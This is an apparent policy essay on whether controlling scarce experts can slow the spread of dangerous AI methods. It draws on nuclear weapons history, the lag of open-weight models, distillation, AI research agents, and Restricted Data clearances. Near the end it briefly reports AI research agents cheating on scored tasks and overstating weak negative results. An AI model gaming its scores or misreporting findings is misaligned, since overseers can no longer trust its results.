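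Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. Governments would also have to dismantle its institutions and materials, and change what the weapons mean to people. This seems more realistic than waiting for experts to retire. The number of people able to reach a given level of ability can fall, but probably only if practice stops nearly everywhere for decades.

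The nuclear record is more encouraging for a government that wants only a delay. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Other governments can use that time to notice the programme and respond.

The delay also depends on who is allowed to learn. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. These states sent their own scientists abroad, often for training in peaceful nuclear technology, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Stopping experts from leaving would not have prevented this training, because the students came to them.

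### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, the laboratory asked two newly qualified physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Officials wanted to know how easily an "Nth country", meaning any further state that wanted the bomb, could do the same. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the project from declassified documents. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give them a hint.

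Livermore had expected the project to last a year. It took three, though the physicists worked part-time and spent about three person-years on it. They chose the harder of the two known approaches, partly because it interested them more, and by April 1967 they had a design for a hypothetical test. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, had told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

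Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the limiting factor was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that the design was shown to work. His *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* points out that the censors removed nearly all of the technical evaluation. In the few sentences that remain, Livermore's reviewers disagree with some of the physicists' numbers and find their confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that the only evidence of success is Frank's remark.

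That now looks too strong. The National Security Archive has published Frank's introduction to the official briefings, in which he called the experiment a success. A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable. Both statements come from people who had access to the secret evaluation or had heard from those who did. The details are still secret, but the three physicists probably produced a design that would have exploded.

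Even so, a design on paper leaves out most of the work that delayed real programmes, and nobody at Livermore had to make the parts. The project's report assumed that an Nth country would need plants costing about $60 million to produce its nuclear material, and that these would employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. Wellerstein adds that shaping the materials and assembling a device safely are far harder than drawing one.

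The physicists also received help that an isolated team would lack. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. They therefore didn't have to build the apparatus and find out why it had failed, which is where the laser builders got stuck. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

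The experiment therefore weakens the claim that designing a simple weapon takes judgement passed down from earlier designers, but it barely affects the evidence about making one. This distinction matters for any method that needs little equipment, because designing the method may be most of the work.

### Skill that moves into machines

Tacit knowledge can also lose its importance without more people learning it. Dennis gives an example from biology, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA. At first the reaction worked in a laboratory only if a technician there had "golden hands", a knack acquired through training and experience. Over time the technique became standard and manufacturers built it into machines. A laboratory can now buy one and needs only to train its staff to use it, so most biologists no longer need the knack.

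Overseeing the early PCR technicians would have slowed other laboratories for a while. Once the machines were on sale, overseeing the technicians would have achieved very little, and a regulator would have had to watch the manufacturers and their customers instead.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows that buying equipment does not always work so well. The programme began in the mid-1970s with ample money, a large technical workforce and a thorough collection of published research. It bought furnaces, presses and measuring instruments from Western companies, but still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a lack of skilled people. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the interception of some purchases also set the programme back, so the lack of skill explains only part of the failure.

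Commercial demand may explain much of the difference between the two cases. Thousands of laboratories wanted PCR, which gave manufacturers a reason to turn technicians' skill into a product. No company could openly sell a complete bomb-making kit, and Iraq had to combine general-purpose machines by itself. Skill with a large commercial market will therefore probably stop being scarce sooner than skill that only a few governments want.

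### Where tacit skill matters most

Slow or uninformative feedback makes a teacher more valuable. Laser builders could see at once that a device had failed, but not why. One scientist who had helped develop the TEA laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Bomb designers got even less information, because an explosion destroys nearby instruments and the surviving measurements mostly record its overall effect, which several explanations could fit.

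The important details that publications leave out are harder to rediscover when trials are expensive, because a newcomer cannot afford to find them by making every possible mistake. The United States could never run enough nuclear tests to check its weapons under all conditions, so it relied on designers' judgement for the rest. But even cheap trials don't always let people learn without help. Some people spent a few hundred pounds on a laser and could not make it work.

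Working with physical materials can also take skill that instructions miss. Batches of material differ, and two parts made from the same drawing are never quite identical. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore had to judge 150 to 200 reports per weapon system each month about parts with nicks, scratches or similar defects. A copied AI program is identical to the original, so software avoids this difficulty, though the program's user may still not know how to improve it.

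Finally, skill is easiest to control when few working examples exist. In 1971, a British university that wanted a TEA laser could visit only a handful of laboratories, whose staff could decide how much to show. An authority overseeing those few laboratories could have slowed everyone else. But each new laboratory that succeeded could teach others, and by 1974 two or three companies were selling the lasers ready-made.

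## Whether published AI methods can be reproduced without the original team

Rival laboratories have recently matched leading AI models within about three to ten months, even though the leaders publish little about their training methods. This is evidence against the idea that the skill stays scarce after publication. But nearly everyone who caught up was already an expert with a large computing cluster, so their speed is weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do with a published method.

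### What AI papers leave out

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a report on its reasoning model R1 and released the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips could run it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek did not release the training data or the settings for the main training stages. For example, it withheld the 800,000 examples it had used to teach smaller models to reason. Anyone repeating the work had to guess how much of each kind of material to include and how to filter it.

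Authors also rarely describe failed runs or explain how they chose their experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They presumably wouldn't need to if published papers showed which experiments to skip.

Large training runs also need debugging that is rarely published. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) discuss whether a state that stole the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and read the company's email for months would have everything it needed. One guest, Shawn Wang, thought it would still lack hard-won skill in managing huge clusters, some of it specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. The other, Alessio Fanelli, compared such a state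 to Soviet chipmakers, who soon fell behind again because they could copy a finished chip but not the process behind it.

Some of these problems are easy to solve once someone runs into them. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, first ran R1 on 16 H100 chips, memory filled up so fast that the system could handle only eight requests at once. Its engineers doubled the number of chips, which raised the limit to 32 requests. They then found that sending requests in batches left chips idle while the slowest answers finished, and they fixed this with a small change to the code. The work took about a week. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* gives the solution and the code, so the next team could skip the problem.

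### How long leaders stay ahead

The best models are usually closed, meaning customers can use them but not download their weights. The time open-weight models take to match them roughly measures how long unpublished knowledge keeps a leading developer ahead.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026. It counts an open model as level unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin, a rule that favors open models. Two government bodies also run their own tests. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British AI Security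 Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later hacking comparison.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on the same day | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
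| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The answer depends heavily on the test. On the results DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which developers had never seen, it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers probably tune their models towards tests they can see. GLM-5.2, which CAISI put six months behind, was only 3.4 months behind on the public index used by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

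Leading companies also keep some models private for a while, so their real lead is longer than outsiders can measure. Six to ten months seems a fair estimate of the lead in general ability, with Raschka's three months as a lower bound.

Unpublished skill explains only part of the time a follower takes to catch up. The follower also has to notice the advance, get the chips and train the model, and Epoch AI allows about three months for the training run alone, so even a company that knew the full method on the first day would still appear to lag.

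Forecasts of a lasting lead have held up poorly. In the interview published in August 2024, Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. That December, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model released seven months earlier. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5 on a composite of tests by SemiAnalysis.

### The first hundred days after R1

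Outsiders trying to reproduce R1 had a description of the method but lacked the data and settings. Within two weeks, Hugging Face had added DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method to a public software library, and a project called TinyZero had reproduced R1's "aha moment", in which a model learns to stop and reconsider, in a small model for under $30.

Matching DeepSeek's scores took longer. In March 2025, about eight weeks after R1's release, *DAPO* (2025) presented a fully open training system that beat a comparable DeepSeek model on a mathematics contest with half as many training steps. The paper, which lists contact addresses at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ByteDance, stated that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details and that outsiders were still struggling to reproduce their results.

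Other groups reproduced the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 on the same contest. Zhang and colleagues list two outside projects whose models of the same size scored 72.7 and 73.0.

These projects began with base models that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released, so they skipped the most expensive stage. Most of their training examples also contained reasoning generated by R1. The project page for Hugging Face's *Open R1*, which set out to rebuild the whole process, still labels it a work in progress. The replications are good evidence that outsiders can quickly recover an undisclosed training method at small scale, but they barely test whether outsiders could have built R1 from scratch.

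Still, people reproducing AI methods have advantages that the laser builders and bomb designers lacked. They can copy code exactly and run small trials quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to train a copy of the old GPT-2 model on eight H100s. Volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025. A contestant could test an idea dozens of times in a day.

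The largest difference between lasers and AI models is that a released model is itself a working example. Laser builders had to arrange a visit to see a working laser, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, query it as often as they like and train another model on the answers. Querying R1 won't reveal how DeepSeek chose its data, but for many purposes other teams no longer need to know.

### Why followers catch up

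There are several ways to catch up, and control of people affects only some of them.

Publication helps developers who are behind, but it also helps the leaders, who read the same papers. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A government could stop researchers in its approved institutions from publishing, but only in its own country and only before the paper is out.

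Independent invention is harder to prevent. After R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind OpenAI's own o1 model. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot AI likewise credits its Kimi K3 model to original design work. OpenAI and Moonshot both had reasons to describe events this way. But DeepSeek's mostly home-grown staff could clearly invent methods themselves, and foreign oversight would not have reached them.

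Controls on experts would have the most effect on staff who change employers or share secrets in conversation. Wang attributed the leak of secrets from the leading laboratories to "San Francisco parties" and to departures in a state that does not enforce non-compete agreements. The value of a departing expert varies a lot. Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral had worked on Meta's Llama models, and the company soon made a model that was better for its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet in early 2024 Fanelli judged that they had still not matched GPT-4. By December 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Raschka's index.

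A laboratory can gain some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, without having the people who know how to produce those abilities. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Distilling R1 can take only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words). Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it.

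Distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, but the smallest student scored only 28.9%. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation may also leave odd weaknesses. Kimi K3 performed well below recent frontier models in a hacking evaluation (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

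Observers disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Moonshot denies that it explains K3's progress, and 佘 notes that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had tightened their defences. This is some evidence against the strongest accusations, though K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and would have kept anything K3 had learned. Watching researchers does not prevent distillation. To do that, the owner of the stronger model has to detect the copying, restrict its customers or withhold the model.

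Finally, followers may use more compute. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave the model substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor. Epoch AI considers compute the main factor in who can compete at the frontier and thinks followers' lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. Limiting their compute would be a matter for chip controls.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Just over six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached about the same score with 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. About 1,700 H100s could perform that many operations in a hundred days.

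### Rich companies that fell behind

Several wealthy companies have struggled to keep up in AI, which suggests that papers and released models are not all a company needs. In 2024 Meta's largest Llama model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at release, but in October 2026 its new Muse Wonder scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, a much smaller company (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Amazon's Ergo also scored below K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, almost four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's.

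Compute does not explain every case either. Grok 4 probably used more than seven times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. The compute figures are speculative and the scores are too close to rank the two models confidently, but xAI does not seem to have gained much from the extra compute.

These cases are the best evidence that published papers leave out something scarce. It may be skill in choosing experiments, but better data, steadier management or a clearer goal would also explain the results. Meta had also spent enormous sums hiring experts from its rivals. If that did not put it ahead, part of the missing skill may belong to whole teams, in which case tracking a few famous individuals would not control it.

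Test scores may also make open models seem closer to the best closed models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one widely used index when it came out, against 58 for the best closed model. The practical difference could be larger than the three-point gap suggests.

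None of this does much to reassure a government worried about one dangerous level of ability, because Meta and Amazon are months behind the frontier and both have passed where it was a year ago.

### An algorithm that runs on thirty chips

The evidence so far comes from methods that need large clusters. If someone instead found a learning algorithm that could train general AI in a hundred days on 30 H100s, one run would cost about $140,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Thousands of groups could afford that.

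If the inventors publish everything, including the code, data and settings, repeating their result takes ordinary engineering skill, such as renting chips, installing software and noticing when a machine fails. Improving the algorithm still takes scarce skill, but even that may spread quickly. The GPT-2 contestants could read the code behind each record, and together they made training more than fifteen times faster in a year. Muon, an optimiser they invented, later proved useful for training much larger models. Overseeing the original inventors after publication might affect who makes the next discovery, but it would not stop others from reproducing the published method.

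If a team publishes a paper but no code, data or trained model, other groups must turn the description into a working program and work out the details it omits. Zhao and colleagues tested a small version of this task on AI agents. They gave each agent the code for one record in training GPT-2 quickly and a description of the next improvement, in pseudocode, plain text or a short paper, then measured how much of the speed-up it recovered. If the old record took ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that reached nine had recovered half. Agents from early 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Newer agents are far more capable, so the result mainly suggests that a good description can still leave real work to do.

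With so many groups trying, each needs only a small chance of success. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 1% chance of getting the algorithm to work within a year, the probability that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000. With only ten groups, it is about 90%. The chances may not be independent, however, because every group may be missing the same detail, as many of the laser builders were. The original team would then be worth overseeing, since a single conversation with one of them could supply that detail. This protection would probably last for months, or perhaps a year or two if trials cannot be done at smaller scale, and would end as soon as any successful group posted its code.

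In the last version, outsiders learn only that the algorithm worked. Epoch AI compares such news to the first four-minute mile, after which other runners knew it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released the first version of o1, though OpenAI had kept the training details secret.

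Both of those followers had more to work from than the news of a result. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and it could watch o1 answer questions and infer roughly what OpenAI had done. People who heard only an announcement about an unfamiliar algorithm would know that a solution exists but have little idea where to look for it. The scarce skill would then be invention, and secrecy might protect the method for years. Oversight of the inventors would be most useful in this case, because only they could give the method away. But officials would have to find them before they published anything, and the announcement would meanwhile attract money and talent to the search.

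## AI systems as a replacement for scarce experts

Overseeing experts gives a government control only if nothing else can supply their skill, and AI systems may now be able to find the methods that experts keep secret. AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, can already do much of the engineering in AI research. They can also produce good ideas when a proof or an automatic score can show whether an idea works. They are much weaker at choosing what to investigate and interpreting unclear results, so experienced people still matter, but it would be risky to assume that this will last.

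### Tutoring and coding

Some visitors to laser laboratories in the 1970s learned little because they did not know what to ask. An AI tutor partly solves this problem because it can read the error messages from a failed training run and point out a mistake the user had not noticed. It can also explain much of what experts could have written down but never did, if it can work out the answer, though it cannot pass on a trade secret it has never encountered.

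Two studies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimate how much AI tools help people who already do the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI tools had multiplied the value of the respondent's work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. On one question, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. METR gives tentative reasons to think such answers are too high. Its trial with software developers probably underestimates the benefit because, as METR (2026) explained in February, the trial was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

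Neither study tests beginners. A regulator would want to know whether people who have never trained a model can do so with AI help, compared with similar people working without it. Beginners may also struggle to notice bad advice, unless it is obvious whether the program works.

An agent that writes the code itself doesn't need a capable person to teach, and the evidence here is better. Anthropic reported producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as it used to. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, infers that the output of Anthropic's researchers has plausibly more than doubled. He considers a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. If each piece of code still took as much reading, thinking and discussion as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise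 suggests that people now use code for things they would once have skipped. Some of the extra code is probably worth little, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### Ideas that came from a model

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) presented a method that finds one without making random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a method that was this fast but made random choices, and one without random choices that was extremely close to this fast. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that closing the remaining gap had been a major open problem for decades, and that his wife had spent about two years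 on it.

The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work carefully and then simplified it. A second paper from the same month, *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), reports that the researchers developed the ideas for two theorems in discussion with ChatGPT-6 Astra.

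These cases weaken the claim that only rare people can invent an important algorithm. But specialists had long since stated the spanning-tree problem exactly, and a reader can check a proof line by line. Nobody has stated as exactly what a brain-like learning algorithm should do, and the only way to check a candidate is to train a model with it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions.

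Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents would have cost about $130 in model time by then, plus the cost of chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, but these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

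The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers could not. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. Two of the three authors had Anthropic affiliations. Still, anyone who wants to do without experts could use the same advantage, since agents can try 150 methods cheaply. The experiment seems to show that a group with one good chip and a way to score its results can get useful training methods without hiring the people who usually invent them.

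### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at AI's effect on a frontier company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

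The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

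METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can check the answer. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate may not carry over to messier work.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, rather than twice that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

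Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

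Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which did not speed up, so better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

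rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old path, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires labour to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The estimate of the labour required depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, the same speed-up would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour, before any allowance for harder ideas.

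A gain near tenfold would affect how many people a regulator has to watch. Three experts working ten times as fast could do ten years of their previous work in one, if they had the models and enough compute. But METR measured a company full of experts, so its result is evidence that AI multiplies experts' skill, not that it lets beginners do without that skill. As long as AI multiplies expertise without replacing it, each expert who escapes oversight matters more than before.

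### Choosing problems and judging results

Opus 4.8 did much worse without a score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running the model the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model time, chips and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as reviewers, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

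The agents did all the engineering without human help and often proposed directions like those the authors had taken. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats.

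The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the text, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions showed nearly all the same faults. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results are better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of what they can do now.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) still found that people were pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, gained nothing from human direction. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the faults and benchmarks, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to help create a benchmark. Those agents also could not reliably find cheating in research work, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their runs for cheating. Someone has to notice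 when a good score is false, which a beginner may fail to do.

Experiments also need compute, which limits what extra labour can achieve. In Cotra's model, a team with a hundredth of its rival's experimental compute needs a hundred times the labour to keep up. AI can supply that labour, but running it also takes chips. Running a hundred agents all year at $4 an hour each would cost $3.5 million, which a state or a well-funded start-up could afford but most individuals could not.

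This limit is weakest in the situation that expert oversight is meant to handle. If general AI needs only thirty chips, each experiment takes little compute and agents can run thousands of them. So if the premise that modest compute is enough holds, the premise that experts have no substitute is less likely to hold. The second premise could still hold if partly correct solutions showed no measurable improvement. The agents in Chen's experiment improved because a slightly better method earned a slightly better score. But an unfamiliar learning algorithm might do nothing useful until nearly every part is right, so someone would need good judgement to tell a promising failure from a hopeless one.

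### From watching people to controlling models

If a model supplies the expertise, a government has to oversee access to the model. While the model is closed, this may be easier than overseeing people. The best closed models run on computers that a few companies control, and those companies can refuse customers, record their requests and close accounts. The June 2026 order on access to Anthropic's Claude models was an early attempt to use this kind of control.

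Companies would still have to recognise which requests help build dangerous systems. Someone building such a system needs much of the same help as an ordinary graduate student, such as loading data, fixing memory errors and comparing training runs. A customer could also split the work among several accounts or companies. Vetting people would still have some value, because employees can use internal models that the public cannot, and some of them could steal the weights.

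Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without an account. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo both have published weights. Even the largest open models could fit on two servers with eight H100s each, a setup that officials who watch for large clusters would not notice.

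The models in these studies will probably have open equivalents soon. Opus 4.8 was in use by August 2026, so if open models stay six to ten months behind, one of similar ability should exist by June 2027. With the same lag, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between May and September 2027, though a model with similar overall scores might still be worse at inventing algorithms. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also improving rapidly at the skills used in AI research.

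If closed models learn to choose problems and judge results as well as experienced researchers, controls on people and on access would together work for perhaps another six to ten months. A government could try to gain more time by forbidding developers to publish model weights. An American ban would apply to Amazon but not to Moonshot, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

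## Nuclear clearances and Restricted Data as a model

Oversight of experts and limits on AI models both lose much of their value once a dangerous method is public. A government might therefore try to keep the method secret from the start, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons since 1946. American law makes some nuclear information secret no matter who discovers it, and lets people see it only after officials have investigated them. Similar secrecy could make sense for one or two AI algorithms that very few people know. It would be much harder to apply to AI research in general, which has a huge open literature and no scarce material comparable to uranium.

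### Information that is secret from birth

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an exception called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category now covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, unless officials have removed it from the category.

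The rule also covers private work. Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it would apply to a Princeton undergraduate working alone. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

The 1946 Act left little room for a civilian nuclear industry, so Congress passed a new Act in 1954 that let companies receive some Restricted Data. It also relaxed the test for releasing information. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), officials had previously asked whether a release would harm national defence, and from 1954 they asked whether it posed an "undue risk". They have since released a good deal of information, much of which competent physicists could have worked out anyway.

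Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Someone who passes it on without that intent, but with reason to believe it will be used to injure the country, faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

### How a person gets access

The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, grants two kinds of clearance. A Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data up to the Top Secret level. An L clearance covers less sensitive material, including Restricted Data marked Confidential. Holders of either clearance also need a work-related reason to see a particular document.

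An employer first puts someone forward for a post that requires access. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*, investigators then check the applicant's fingerprints, credit and other records, and interview people about the applicant's character and loyalty. An official reviews the results and decides whether to grant access. An applicant can contest a refusal before an administrative judge, but this may take a long time. In *Personnel Security Hearing*, Rotman (2026) ruled on a case that had begun almost a year earlier.

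The head of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This suggests that officials rarely find a reason to turn away someone an employer wants. Vetting may still be useful, since many unsuitable people presumably never apply.

Until recently, officials reinvestigated each clearance holder every few years. They now rely mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers constantly check official records and alert officials to possible problems. The main federal investigating agency stopped offering most routine reinvestigations in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The Energy Department had already made the change and now reinvestigates only when it cannot resolve an alert or something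 a holder has reported. Its Top Secret reinvestigations of contractors fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the last. But alerts also create work, and the number awaiting further investigation across the government tripled to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the council's *Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for workers with security clearances, regularly publishes waiting times for clearances. Its figures for the Energy Department in fiscal 2024 and early 2025 (*Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics*) cannot be compared directly with its 2026 figures for defence contractors, because the older method leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

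| Initial clearance | Average days | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, Top Secret, fiscal 2024 | 144 to 174 | Fastest 90% |
| Energy Department, Secret, fiscal 2024 | 82 to 98 | Fastest 90% |
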